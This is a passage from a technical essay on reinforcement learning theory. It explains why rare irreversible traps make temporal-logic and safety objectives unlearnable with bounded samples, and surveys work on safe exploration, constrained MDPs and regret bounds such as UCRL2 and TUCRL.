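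Every formula that isn't finitary has such a sequence. The proof translates the formula into a finite automaton, a device with finitely many states that reads the sequence of events one step at a time. In the long run the automaton goes round in cycles, each of which counts as either satisfying or violating the formula. If the automaton could never get from a satisfying cycle to a violating one, or from a violating cycle to a satisfying one, the verdict would be final as soon as the automaton entered a cycle, and the formula would be finitary. So the automaton for any other formula has a cycle from which the verdict can still be reversed.

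The next step is to build two environments around that cycle. In each, the states are labelled so that going round a loop repeats the undecided pattern, and on each lap there is a probability p of leaving the loop. As in the first pair, the two environments differ in which action leads to success. The learner faces the same choice as with "eventually reach h", so the same lower bound applies.

The lower bound on the number of samples grows even when ε, δ, and the numbers of states and actions are fixed, so the obstacle would remain even if the number of samples were allowed to grow exponentially, rather than polynomially, in those quantities.

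### What a deadline costs

The proof that finitary formulas are learnable is constructive. The automaton for such a formula reaches a verdict within H steps. If we add the automaton's state to the machine's state and give a reward of 1 for a favourable verdict, the task becomes maximising total reward over H steps. Dann and colleagues had already given a PAC algorithm for such tasks in 2019. Its sample bound contains terms that grow with the third and fourth powers of H, and in the worst case the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. These are upper bounds, and an easy task may need far fewer samples.

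The number of samples needed also has a lower bound that grows with the deadline. Suppose the goal is to survive one million steps in a pair of environments, one where running is dangerous and one where resting is. If the risk per step is about one in 9.5 million, always taking the dangerous action means a 10 per cent chance of destruction. A learner that does not know which action is dangerous can do no better than toss a coin once and keep to the result, which lowers its chance of survival by five percentage points in each environment. To come within five points of the best, the learner must therefore detect any larger risk. Doing so with 95 per cent reliability takes about 22 million samples. A deadline of ten million steps raises this to about 220 million, and with no deadline, no finite number of samples is enough.

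### What the experiments add

Yang and colleagues also tested fifteen existing algorithms, each combining one of five ways of turning a formula into rewards with one of three standard learning rules. On the pair with the states g, h and q, they set p to five values from 0.1 down to 0.001, and the number of samples to 21 values from 10 to 100,000. They repeated training for each combination to estimate how often the learned policy came within ε = 0.1 of the best.

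For each p, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples increased, and for smaller p the rise came later. According to the paper, the number of samples needed for a 90 per cent success rate "grows exponentially" as p falls. But the values of p were spaced geometrically, each about 3.2 times smaller than the last, so a number simply proportional to 1/p would also be multiplied by about 3.2 at each step and would look exponential when counted in steps. The theoretical minimum is roughly proportional to 1/p, rising from about 16 samples at p = 0.1 to about 1,600 at p = 0.001. The lower bound does not imply growth that is exponential in 1/p, and the simple learner described above needs no more than the minimum.

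The case for impossibility rests on the proof, since the experiments show only that the number of samples these algorithms need depends on a probability the user doesn't know. They do not show a rare danger going unnoticed after a long record without incident, because a risk of one in a thousand is easy to find within 100,000 samples. In a second test environment, a grid whose cells hold the machine in place with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, none of the varied probabilities was small.

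### Objectives that tolerate a wrong model

The impossibility theorems don't apply to discounted rewards because discounted rewards are robust. Alur and colleagues attribute this robustness to the simulation lemma of Kearns and Singh. Comparing environments A and B using shared random draws gives a version of that lemma.

Suppose that at every state and action, the true environment and the learner's model can share their draws so that they disagree with probability at most β. Copies of the same policy in the two environments are then still together after t steps with probability at least (1 − β)ᵗ. Let each reward lie between 0 and 1, and scale the total so that collecting 1 at every step for ever is worth exactly 1. The reward t steps ahead then has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, and it can differ between the copies only if they have separated by that time. Adding up the weights shows that the value of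 the policy differs between model and reality by at most

γβ / (1 − γ + γβ),

which is less than β/(1 − γ). The best policy in the model falls short of the best policy in reality by at most twice this amount, since the learner may overrate its own choice and underrate the alternative.

With γ = 0.99, a β of one in 20,000 is enough to keep the shortfall to about 0.01, even if the environment contains transitions with probability one in a billion. The learner can treat them as impossible, because the objective gives almost no weight to the time by which they are likely to have happened. A finite deadline has the same effect, since over H steps the copies separate with probability at most Hβ.

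Yang and colleagues (2023) extend this to a general class of objectives, treating an objective as a rule that gives a score to every infinite sequence of events. The rule is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a number H such that any two sequences that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. For discounted rewards with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, H is 459. For "always safe", no H works for any ε below 1, because a sequence that stays safe forever scores 1 and one that stays safe for H steps and then fails scores 0, however large H is.

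Every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. One can prove this by cutting each course of events off after H steps, completing it in some arbitrary fixed way and using the score of the completed version. If H is large enough, this changes no score by more than ε. The new score depends on only the first H steps, so an algorithm for tasks with a deadline can learn it if the algorithm treats each possible history as a separate state.

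Continuity in this sense, which applies to courses of events, implies robustness to small changes in transition probabilities. If such a change alters the outcome of each step with probability at most β, the first H steps remain the same with probability at least 1 − Hβ. For scores between 0 and 1, a policy's value then changes by at most Hβ + ε.

The condition is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. The paper gives the example of an objective that assigns 0 to the single sequence abaabaaab…, in which the runs of a's keep growing, and 1 to every other sequence. This objective isn't continuous, because another sequence can match this one for any number of steps before differing, yet still receive 1. In a finite environment, though, a policy that looks only at the present state has no chance of producing exactly this sequence. Every such policy is therefore optimal, and the learner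 needs no data. According to the paper, no objective in the literature is known to be learnable for a reason like this, so in practice the condition seems to cover most of what can be learned.

### The price of discounting

If a learner can meet an objective without knowing about rare transitions, those transitions must have little effect on the objective. In the earlier machine example, each step of running has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the machine, the reward is 1 per intact step, and γ = 0.99. If values are scaled so that working forever has a value of 1, always running has a value of about 0.999. Always running is certain to destroy the machine eventually, but this lowers the value by only about 0.1 per cent, so a learner required to come within 1 per cent of the best value can do it and still meet the PAC guarantee.

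That valuation is sensible for someone who will use the machine for a few hundred steps, but the objective is wrong for someone who wants the machine to last, and no amount of data will correct it.

An obvious remedy is to attach a large penalty to destruction, equal to L steps of work. At a risk of 0.00001 per step, this penalty lowers the always-running policy's expected total by about L/1,000, from about 100. If a slow, harmless mode yields a total of about 50, a learner with an accurate estimate of the risk will choose that mode once L exceeds about 50,000.

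But the learner has to know the risk, and a larger penalty makes smaller risks matter. Consider again the pair of environments in which either running or resting is dangerous, with 1 unit of reward for every step on which the machine is intact. The learner must come within 1 unit of the best total, which is 100, with 95 per cent reliability. The same reasoning as before gives the following minimum numbers of samples:

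| Penalty, in steps of work | Risk per step that the learner must detect | Samples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 4,900 | 11,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 5.8 million |
| 5 million | 1 in 250 million | 580 million |

For large penalties, the number of samples required grows in proportion to the penalty. The guarantee still exists for any finite penalty, because a PAC guarantee allows more samples when the tolerance is small compared with the range of rewards. Raising γ towards 1 has much the same effect as raising the penalty. If the tolerance stays at a fixed percentage of the best total, cutting 1 − γ to a tenth requires about ten times as many samples. Some finite number of samples is enough unless the penalty is infinite or there is no discounting. The designer therefore has to decide how bad destruction is and how far ahead to look, and those decisions determine the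 smallest risk the learner must be able to find.

Several languages that resemble temporal logic make the same trade less visibly. In Littman and colleagues' geometric temporal logic, each "always" or "eventually" expires at every step with a fixed probability, so "always safe" means "safe until a random moment". Other methods keep the original formula but translate it into discounted rewards with an adjustable setting, and the resulting policy becomes optimal for the formula as the setting approaches a limit. Yang and colleagues prove that geometric temporal logic is PAC-learnable, and so is one of these translations at any fixed setting. They say that their proof method carries over to the others. In each case, the learner learns to optimize the substitute objective. Alur and colleagues point out that the substitute has the right optimal policy only when the setting is close enough to its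 limit, and how close it must be depends on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know.

Alur and colleagues show that a large class of translations must fail even if they alter the environment as well as the objective. The translator has to work without knowing the transition probabilities, so it turns two nearly identical environments into two nearly identical altered ones. If the new objective were robust, the best policy for one altered environment would be nearly the best for the other. If near-optimal policies also stayed near-optimal when translated back, staying safe for ever would itself be robust, which it is not. The proof covers translations in which one step of the altered environment takes at most a fixed number of steps in the original. Alur and colleagues leave open whether translations without this limit could do better at turning formulas into discounted rewards,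 but they warn that simulating the altered environment might then be computationally hard, because a single step could take any length of time.

### Convergence without a date

Convergence in the limit is a weaker requirement than a PAC guarantee, because it sets no bound on the number of samples. Algorithms such as Q-learning achieve it for discounted rewards. Alur and colleagues did not know of an algorithm that achieves it for all formulas of temporal logic, and they listed the question as an open problem.

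One natural approach is to translate formulas into average rewards, which count later rewards as much as earlier ones. But Alur and colleagues found that no single reward scheme works in all environments for the goal that some event b happen infinitely often. If b happens infinitely often but ever more rarely, the goal is met, yet the average reward can be almost as low as if b never happened. They asked whether a scheme could succeed if it were tailored to the environment's states and actions, but still not to its probabilities.

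*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) answers yes to both questions, provided the rewards can depend on a finite memory of what has happened. The paper proves that this memory is necessary in general. The translation exists for every formula of temporal logic and for the wider class of ω-regular objectives, the goals that a finite automaton reading an infinite sequence can check. A policy that is best for the translated rewards is also best for the original goal, whatever the transition probabilities are.

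The paper then proves that a learning algorithm for average rewards converges, even in environments where different policies can end up in separate regions with no path between them. Environments with traps can have this structure, so the result covers the cases relevant here. A learner can therefore approach the best policy for "always safe" in the limit.

This doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorems, because convergence doesn't require the learner to be right by any fixed number of samples. Average reward is no more robust than the safety goal it replaces. In the pair with states g, h and q, a learner that follows a coin toss until it sees a departure will converge, but after n samples it is still wrong with probability ½(1 − p)ⁿ.

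If p is one in a billion, the probability of being wrong is 49.5 per cent after ten million samples and about 0.002 per cent after ten billion. If p is one in a trillion, the probability is still 49.5 per cent after ten billion samples. So even if we know that the learner converges, we cannot say how many samples it needs before its policy is probably good. Alur and colleagues observe that convergence can be arbitrarily slow and that its rate can depend on the transition probabilities.

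A learner could instead report, whenever it is stopped, how far its policy might be from the best one. Yang and colleagues describe such an algorithm, by Ashok and colleagues (2019), for goals that require something to happen eventually. It returns a policy and a margin ε within a given time budget. The margin may be 1, which holds for every policy and so gives the user no information. Perez and colleagues note that even this algorithm relies on a known minimum transition probability.

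## Exploring when the accident is the only evidence

A learner with a generative model can observe a thousand simulated breakdowns before choosing a policy, but a learner with one machine and no resets puts that machine at risk each time it tries a dangerous action. Suppose the learner collects its data by acting in environment A or B, which, as before, differ only in that the suspect action enters a trap in B with probability p. Suppose also that the trap gives no warning, so nothing before the accident distinguishes B from A.

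### Finding out means having the accident

Under these conditions, the learner can find out that it is in B only by entering the trap, so the probability of finding out equals the probability of an accident. If a learner's accident probability is at most 1 per cent, at least 99 per cent of its runs in B end with a clean record, however long they last and however cleverly it explores. With a generative model, more samples made a clean record less likely without risking an accident, but here a clean record can become less likely only if an accident becomes more likely.

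The shared random draws from the earlier comparison give the exact probability. Let N be the number of times the learner would ever use the suspect action in A. The copy in B makes the same choices until the accident, so its accident probability is the average of

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

over the learner's runs in A.

A learner therefore cannot be both reliable and safe. Suppose we want it to reject the suspect action in B and accept it in A, each with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The two copies make the same decision unless an accident happens. So the copy in B can reject the action only if the copy in A also rejects it, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time, or if there has been an accident. The probability of an accident in B is therefore at least 90 per cent. If the allowed error in each environment is δ, this probability is at least 1 − 2δ.

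This bound does not depend on p, which only affects how many uses it takes to reach the bound. The chance of an accident reaches 90 per cent after four uses if p is one half, and after about 2.3 million if p is one in a million.

### What it costs to avoid the accident

A learner can keep its accident probability below 1 per cent by using the suspect action rarely or never. How rarely depends on how large p might be. If p is 1 in B, the first use causes the accident, so the accident probability is the probability that the learner ever uses the action. A learner that must stay below 1 per cent for every p up to 1 can therefore use the action in at most 1 per cent of its runs. The same limit holds in A, where the action is harmless, because the learner can't tell A from B before its first use. If the suspect action is the machine's fast mode, which earns 1 per step while the slow mode earns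 one half, the learner's expected long-run average in A is at most 0.505.

A known upper limit on p makes this less strict. If p is at most one in 1,000, the learner can use the action ten times in total and keep the risk of catastrophe below 1 per cent. If p is at most one in a million, it can use the action about 10,000 times. In either case, it then has to stop using the action permanently, even if every use went well.

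*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves a more general version. The learner starts with a set of actions it knows are safe, and even knowing exactly how those actions perform would not show that any other action is safe. A learner that must respect the constraint in every round must therefore stay within that set. If the best action in the set is worse than the best safe action overall by c*, the learner loses at least c* in every round. The proof needs only a strict requirement and a lack of information about untried actions, so it applies even if violations are neither rare nor permanent.

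In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut study a case in which the loss is irrecoverable but not rare. In each round the learner can abstain, which earns nothing and reveals nothing, or commit, which earns at most 1 but may lose any amount. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, all with inputs unlike anything the learner knows, and committing might earn 1 in every round or lose 999 in every round. Never committing gives up a total of 1,000 if committing is safe, while committing even once loses at least 999 if it is not. One commitment would usually show the learner which case it is in, but only after any loss has occurred.

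### Certain traps and rare traps

If p is 1, a learner that has never used the suspect action has no evidence about it. With a rare trap, however, each harmless use adds to the apparent evidence that the action is safe.

One common way to estimate a risk is to keep a count for each possible next state and divide it by the total. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) do this in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, starting from counts that represent the learner's initial beliefs. If the initial counts are one for survival and one for the trap, the estimated risk after n harmless uses is 1/(n + 2). Suppose the true risk is one in 10,000 on every use. The estimate starts at one half and drops below the true risk after about 10,000 harmless uses. About 37 per cent of learners survive that long. The 5 per cent that survive 30,000 uses estimate the risk at a third of its real value.

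Mitta and colleagues warn against relying on such an estimate alone, because a learner may prefer an action whose estimated risk is lower but rests on less evidence. They also compute a variance and use it to bound the risk at a chosen confidence level. In the example, a bound of this kind at 99 per cent confidence is about 11/n, so it stays above the true risk for the first 110,000 or so harmless uses. Fewer than two learners in 100,000 survive that long. Such a bound prevents most of the false confidence, but the learner still can't determine from it whether p is zero.

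A measure of uncertainty based on how much observations vary can mislead. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* that the observed costs of an unsafe action may not vary at all until a rare high cost occurs. Their algorithm therefore uses observed variance when it explores for reward, but not when it decides which actions to rule out as unsafe.

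### Other people's records

A learner can find out about an accident from other machines' records without having one itself. One report from any machine that has used an action is enough to show whether it is a trap if the accident is certain, but a thousand favourable reports may not be enough if the accident is rare. If 1,000 machines each make 100 runs, with a one-in-a-million risk of an accident on each run, the chance that none has an accident is about 90 per cent, the same as for one machine that makes 100,000 runs.

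Such records can still justify limited use. Suppose a learner uses the action 2,750 times if the 100,000 runs include no accident, and never uses it otherwise. The probability that it causes an accident is then below 1 per cent for every p. Without the records, even one planned use would break that standard for some values of p. The number of permitted uses grows in proportion to the number of recorded runs, but no finite record permits unlimited use.

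A fleet as a whole still learns that an action can cause an accident only by having one. If 10,000 machines each use the action 1,000 times and p is one in a million, each machine has about a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident, but the fleet is almost certain to have at least one. If every machine stops using the action as soon as the first accident happens, the fleet loses only one machine. Losing one machine to learn of the danger is worthwhile if the others survive, but this isn't possible if there is only one machine or if one accident would destroy them all.

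Destroyed machines may also send no reports, in which case no report will mention an accident, whatever the value of p. If the action always destroys the machine, an attentive reader might notice that no surviving machine has ever used it. But if it rarely does, the survivors will report many harmless uses, and a reader could discover the losses only by comparing the number of survivors with the number of machines sent out.

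Plaut and colleagues describe a method by Grinsztajn and colleagues that infers irreversibility from the order of events. If one state always comes before another in a set of recorded runs, the learner concludes that it can't return from the later state to the earlier one. But some of those runs must already include the irreversible transition, so the method needs a simulator, resets or records of someone else's accidents.

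### Staying able to return

Some traps can be recognised from outside, and Moldovan and Abbeel's method depends on this. Their δ-safe learner must have a probability of at least δ, averaged over all the environments it considers possible, of returning home when someone recalls it. It must use the same return policy in all of them. Suppose a robot knows that one of two roads leads home and the other into a ditch, but not which is which. A way home certainly exists, but once the robot reaches the fork, its chance of getting home is only one half.

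Averaging the possible environments into one can make an unsafe policy look safe, as with the earlier robot whose attempts to return always succeed in one of two equally likely environments and never in the other. But calculating the true chance of return for every policy is impractical. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no one knows an algorithm that solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Their proof uses 3SAT, a logic puzzle made of clauses that each offer three statements. Solving it means choosing which statements are true so that every clause contains at least one true statement. In the matching environment, the way home passes through one state per clause, and the learner can leave a state only if the corresponding statement is true. If the learner considers every assignment of truth values equally likely, it has some chance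 of getting home if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

Their algorithm therefore calculates a lower bound on the chance of return. It uses the averaged transition probabilities but subtracts a penalty wherever the learner is unsure of them. For a state s and an action a, the correction is

σ(s, a) = Σ E[min(0, P(s′) − E[P(s′)])],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P(s′) is the uncertain probability of moving there, and E is the average under the learner's beliefs.

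An attempt gets the robot home with probability 1 or 0, and the average is one half. "Home" and "still away" each contribute −¼, so the correction σ is −½. Let v be the estimated chance of getting home if the robot keeps trying. Without the correction, v = ½ + ½v, which gives v = 1. With it, v = −½ + ½ + ½v, which gives v = 0. The true chance is one half, so the algorithm is too cautious here. If the return works in four environments out of five, the same calculation gives a 40 per cent chance of failure when the real chance is 20 per cent. Moldovan and Abbeel report that their method overestimated the danger by the same factor of two in a grid-world test.

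The algorithm finds the best return policy and its lower bound for every state, then looks for the most informative exploration policy that keeps the chance of return at least δ. It repeats both calculations after every step, treating the current state as home. The guarantee therefore covers each plan separately, and the paper does not bound the total risk of a long exploration.

They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring an area of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km, based on real elevation data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could drive into a crater and be unable to get out. It could also measure the height of the ground at a distance, though less accurately the further away it was. After 15,000 steps, its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, had fallen by the following amounts:

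| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| none | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater and learned least. A rover with a requirement of 0.98 did just as badly when it calculated its chance of return from the best estimate of the transitions. With a requirement of 1, the rover could not explore. The paper gives only one figure for each setting, but the differences are large. With a requirement of 0.98, the method took about 5.9 seconds of planning per step, compared with 1.6 seconds for unrestricted exploration.

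Caution helped the rover explore because the rover could inspect a crater without driving in. Moldovan and Abbeel say that learning about actions before taking them is critical for safety. Mitta and colleagues similarly rely on a learner that can see every state within a fixed number of steps and tell which ones are unsafe, so it has to learn only how likely it is to slip into one. Neither approach would help much against a trap that looks like ordinary ground. δ-safety is defined by the learner's beliefs, so if those beliefs give a hidden trap almost no probability, a policy that leads straight into it can count as δ-safe.

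### When the learner survives its accidents

In *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) need no warning signs because their learner survives every failure. It chooses among several machines, and machine n succeeds with an unknown probability μₙ on each use. Their measure, the handicap, is the number of times the learner uses an unsafe machine.

If only flawless machines count as safe, the learner can discard a machine the first time it fails. This never removes a safe machine, and the expected number of uses of an unsafe one is at most 1/(1 − μₙ). For a machine that fails one time in a million, this bound is a million uses. The bound is finite for each unsafe machine, but no single bound holds for all of them, and the user can't calculate it without knowing μₙ.

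To get a bound that the user can calculate in advance, Castellano and colleagues leave a gap between safe and unsafe. A safe machine succeeds with probability at least μ + ε, an unsafe one with probability at most μ, and the guarantees do not cover machines in between. For each machine, the learner divides the probability of its record at a success rate of μ by the probability of the same record at μ + ε, and discards the machine once this ratio reaches 1/α. Every unsafe machine that stays in use is eventually discarded with probability 1, and each safe machine has a probability of at least 1 − α of never being discarded. The expected number of uses of an unsafe machine is at most

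1 + log(1/α)/D, where D = μ log(μ/(μ + ε)) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − μ − ε)).

D measures how much evidence one use provides when the machine's success rate is exactly μ. If unsafe machines fail at least 10 per cent of the time, safe ones fail at most 5 per cent, and α is 0.1, the bound is about 112 uses. If the two failure rates are instead two in a million and one in a million, the bound is about six million uses. As the gap between the rates closes, D goes to zero and the bound grows without limit.

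When failures are rarer, the test has to be longer, but the number of failures during it hardly changes. A machine that fails 10 per cent of the time will fail about 11 times in a test of 112 uses, and one that fails twice in a million uses will fail about 12 times in a test of six million.

However, the test needs those failures. Each success lowers the ratio, so the learner never discards a machine that hasn't failed. In both examples, each failure doubles the ratio, which has to reach 10, so even the worst machine must fail at least four times before the learner discards it. If the first failure destroyed the learner, it would never discard any machine, because it would see only successes, which make a machine look safer.

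### Lower bounds on violations

Several results from 2024 to 2026 set limits on how safely or how quickly a learner can find out what is unsafe. Most assume that the learner learns in episodes that each start afresh, so they have little to do with irreversibility.

Rarity matters most in the bound of Zuo and colleagues. Each decision in their model has a cost with a limit on its mean, and the learner may exceed the limit while it explores. An action is unsafe if its own mean cost is too high or if it can lead to a dead end, a state in which every action is unsafe. An action whose mean cost exceeds the limit by Δ has difficulty κ = 1/Δ². At a dead end, one adds up the difficulties of all the actions. If another action leads to that dead end with probability P, its difficulty is the sum divided by P, or the smallest such value if it can lead to several dead ends. They then prove, for a family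 of tree-shaped environments, that a learner needs on average at least

(κ/32) log(1/(2δ))

uses of an unsafe action to rule it out, where δ is the permitted chance of error both there and in similar environments where the action is safe.

Suppose a dead end has two actions, each a quarter over the limit, and the step into it has a probability of one in a million. Then κ is 32 million, and for δ = 0.01 the learner needs about 3.9 million uses on average, during which it visits the dead end about four times. The bound comes from the rarity of the step and the small excess over the limit. If the dead end were permanent and gave no warning, the earlier argument would apply, and a learner with the same 1 per cent error in each direction would have an accident with probability at least 98 per cent.

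*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) finds a limit that has nothing to do with accidents, since it applies even to a learner with a generative model. To return an exactly safe policy with a probability of at least two thirds, the learner needs a number of samples at least proportional to

|S||A| / ((1 − γ)ρ²),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor and ρ is a margin by which some policies satisfy the constraint. Halving the margin quadruples the bound. The difficulty is in telling policies just inside the limit from policies just outside it, so the result is about the amount of data needed and not about violations during learning. The slightly earlier *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) also builds its hard case from small differences, in this case between the transition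 probabilities of competing actions.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that a learner can't explore an unknown environment without violations unless it assumes something more, because it can't know that an action is unsafe until it has tried it. This argument applies even when violations are common and reversible, but it doesn't give a numerical bound. Their algorithm guarantees that the share of episodes with a violation above any fixed size goes to zero. This is useful if each episode starts afresh, but the total number of violations can still grow without limit, and a learner without resets may not survive the first. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) keeps the learner safe from the first episode, but only by giving it a policy already known to be safe, such as doing nothing.

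Allowing small violations removes much of the difficulty. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu and Li (2026) show that a learner acting in episodes of length H can find a policy within ε of the best, with a violation of at most ε, in a number of episodes roughly proportional to |S||A|H³/ε². This matches the known lower bound for environments without constraints, so the constraints make learning no harder. For the stricter case, which allows no violation, their result matches the lower bound for a learner with a generative model, which can sample any state and action at will. They conclude that learning by acting is as easy as learning from such samples. The two are very different when the environment has a permanent trap and no resets, as the earlier pair of environments with an immediately fatal action showed.

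## Regret when a loss is permanent

When a learner acts in episodes, the loss from a bad episode doesn't carry over to later ones. In a single run without resets, regret keeps growing after a catastrophe because the comparison policy continues to receive reward while the learner receives none.

The usual goal of sublinear regret, written o(T), can still allow large losses early on. For example, a regret of 1,000√T averages one unit per step over the first million steps, and falls to a thousandth of a unit per step only when averaged over a trillion.

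### Why the standard bounds need a way back

Auer and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for environments with a finite diameter. The diameter D is the longest average time needed to get from one state to another, using the policy that is fastest on average for each pair of states. An environment with a finite diameter is called communicating, because every state can be reached from every other under some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel call this property ergodicity, but in work on regret "ergodic" usually means that every policy eventually visits every state.

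Their algorithm, UCRL2, is optimistic. It considers all the environments that are statistically compatible with its record, picks the one that allows the highest average reward, and follows the best policy for that environment. It recalculates once it has doubled its number of uses of some action in some state. For rewards between 0 and 1, its regret after T steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

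34 · D · S · √(A T log(T/δ)),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

The diameter D appears in the bound because it limits how much reward a learner can lose from one unlucky transition. From any state s, the learner can reach any other state s′ in at most D steps on average, giving up at most D units of reward, and then do as well as if it had started there. Its expected long-run reward from s is therefore at most D units lower than from s′, so an error in an estimated transition probability reduces expected reward by at most about D times the size of the error. These errors shrink like 1/√n after n uses of an action, and their sum over all uses grows like √T.

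If there is a trap, the difference in total reward between being outside it and being inside it grows with the number of steps remaining, so the difference has no fixed limit. Auer and colleagues say that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for interesting regret bounds, because exploration may take the learner into a bad part of the environment.

"Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning" also proves that regret must grow with the diameter. For any algorithm, some environment with diameter D, S states and A actions forces an expected regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT) over T steps, provided that T is at least DSA and that S and A are each at least ten. With ten states, ten actions and a diameter of one million, no algorithm can guarantee an average shortfall below a thousandth of a unit of reward per step until about 22 billion steps have passed. The number of steps required is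 proportional to the diameter.

### Work or rest

Let A be an environment in which working gives a reward of 1 and resting gives ½. Let B be the same, except that each time the learner works, it also enters a trap with probability p, and in the trap the reward is always 0. This is the earlier machine with a fast and a slow mode, but here we measure regret. The best average reward in A is 1. In B it is ½, which the learner gets by resting forever, because any policy that keeps working eventually enters the trap.

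We run copies of the same learner in A and B, using the same random draws for both. Let K be the average number of times the learner rests during the first T steps in A. Each rest adds half a unit of regret, so the learner's expected regret in A is K/2.

In B, the learner earns rewards only until it enters the trap:

- It works at most 1/p times on average, counting the use that enters the trap, and earns 1 each time.
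- It rests at most K times on average, because it makes the same choices as the copy in A until it enters the trap, and it earns ½ each time.

Its expected earnings in B are therefore at most 1/p + K/2. The comparison is T/2, so its expected regret in B is at least

T/2 − 1/p − K/2.

If the learner has sublinear regret in A, then K/2 is o(T), and its regret in B is at least T/2 − 1/p − o(T). This lower bound grows in proportion to T, so no learner has sublinear regret in both environments. With p = 0.0001 and T = one million, the regret in B is at least 490,000 minus the regret in A. A learner with a regret of 10,000 in A therefore has a regret of at least 480,000 in B, where resting would have earned 500,000.

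Adding the two regrets gives an inequality that holds for every learner, whatever it is designed to do:

regret in A + regret in B ≥ T/2 − 1/p.

In the example, always resting has a regret of 500,000 in A and zero in B, while always working has a regret of zero in A and about 490,000 in B. A learner that tosses a coin once and sticks to the result has an expected regret of about 250,000 in A and 245,000 in B. No learner can keep its expected regret below 245,000 in both A and B.

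Irreversibility alone rules out sublinear regret in both environments, even when the danger isn't rare. If p is 1, the first use of work enters the trap, and the regret in B is at least T/2 − 1 − o(T).

### What rarity adds

If p is 1, one draw from a generative model is enough for the learner to avoid regret in either environment. If p is 0.0001, the learner needs about 46,000 draws to have a 99 per cent chance of seeing the trap. If none of its draws shows the trap, the learner still has to choose between working and resting, and the inequality above applies.

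Rarity also makes the regret look good for a while. Until the accident, a learner that works in B earns twice as much as the comparison policy, so its regret is negative. If the accident happens after 10,000 steps of work, the learner is 5,000 units ahead. Its lead then shrinks by half a unit per step, so its regret becomes positive only after another 10,000 steps.

When p is 0.0001, always working has a higher expected total than always resting over any period shorter than about 16,000 steps. Over one million steps, the same is true for any p below about 1.6 in a million. But sublinear regret is a condition on what happens as T grows without limit, and for any positive p, always resting has the higher expected total once T is large enough.

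### When the machine can be repaired

Suppose a broken machine in B has a one in 30,000 chance of returning to service at each step. If p is 0.0001, always working gives an average of 10,000 productive steps followed by an average of 30,000 idle ones. The average reward is therefore one quarter, and resting is still better.

A learner can now have low regret in both environments by working until the first breakdown, waiting for the repair and then resting forever. In A it never stops working and has no regret. In B it earns about 10,000 units over 40,000 steps, while resting would have earned 20,000, so its regret is about 10,000 however long it runs. If a repair takes R steps on average, the regret is (R − 1/p)/2, which grows without limit as R increases, and a permanent trap is the case in which the repair never comes.

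This learner relies on knowing that A and B are the only possibilities. A learner that has to estimate the risk and the repair time needs more breakdowns, but it can recover from them. UCRL2 has sublinear regret here because the diameter, which is the average time from broken to working, is finite at 30,000 steps. The guarantee is weak, though, because with δ = 0.01 the regret bound is larger than T until about 300 trillion steps have passed. The bound has to cover every environment with two states, two actions and this diameter, so the actual regret may be far smaller.

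Suppose instead that a repair takes one step but a breakdown happens only once in a million uses. The diameter is then one million, because it includes the time needed to reach the broken state, even though no one wants to reach it. A rare event can therefore weaken the guarantee even when it does almost no harm.

### Treating an unseen transition as absent

Environment A also has an infinite diameter if the learner's list of states includes the trap. This is harmless because nothing in A leads to the trap, but it means the bound for UCRL2 does not apply.

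Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) point out in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* that lists of states commonly include unreachable ones. In the video game Breakout, for example, a brick wall with a hole in the middle is a valid image, but a game that starts with a solid wall never produces it. In a standard test problem about a taxi, 100 of the 500 states are unreachable. An optimistic algorithm assumes that a state it has never visited gives the maximum reward, so it may search for an unreachable state forever, with linear regret.

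Their algorithm, TUCRL, solves this by treating some transitions as absent. Suppose it has used an action n times in some state without ever reaching a particular unvisited state. It calculates the largest transition probability that is still plausible, which is about

(49/3) · b / (n − 1), where b = log(2SAt/δ),

and t is the number of steps so far. If this is below the threshold (49/3) · b · √(SA/t), the algorithm sets the probability to zero. The factor b cancels, so the rule is to drop the transition when

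n − 1 > √(t/(SA)).

With three states and two actions, the required number of uses is about 10,000 after 600 million steps. At that point, if δ is 0.01, TUCRL drops any unseen transition whose largest plausible probability is below about 4.5 per cent. A transition with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 10,000 uses, so TUCRL will often drop transitions that exist. It corrects for this by raising the required number of uses as t grows. If TUCRL has stopped using an action, the requirement eventually exceeds the number of times the action was used, and TUCRL then restores the transition and tries the action again.

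With the maximum reward set to 1, the regret is at most of the order of

D_C √(Γ S_C A T log(SAT/δ)) + D_C² S³ A log²(SAT/δ).

Here D_C and S_C are the diameter and number of states of the part the learner can reach, and Γ is the largest number of next states any action there can lead to. The second term covers an early period in which regret may grow linearly.

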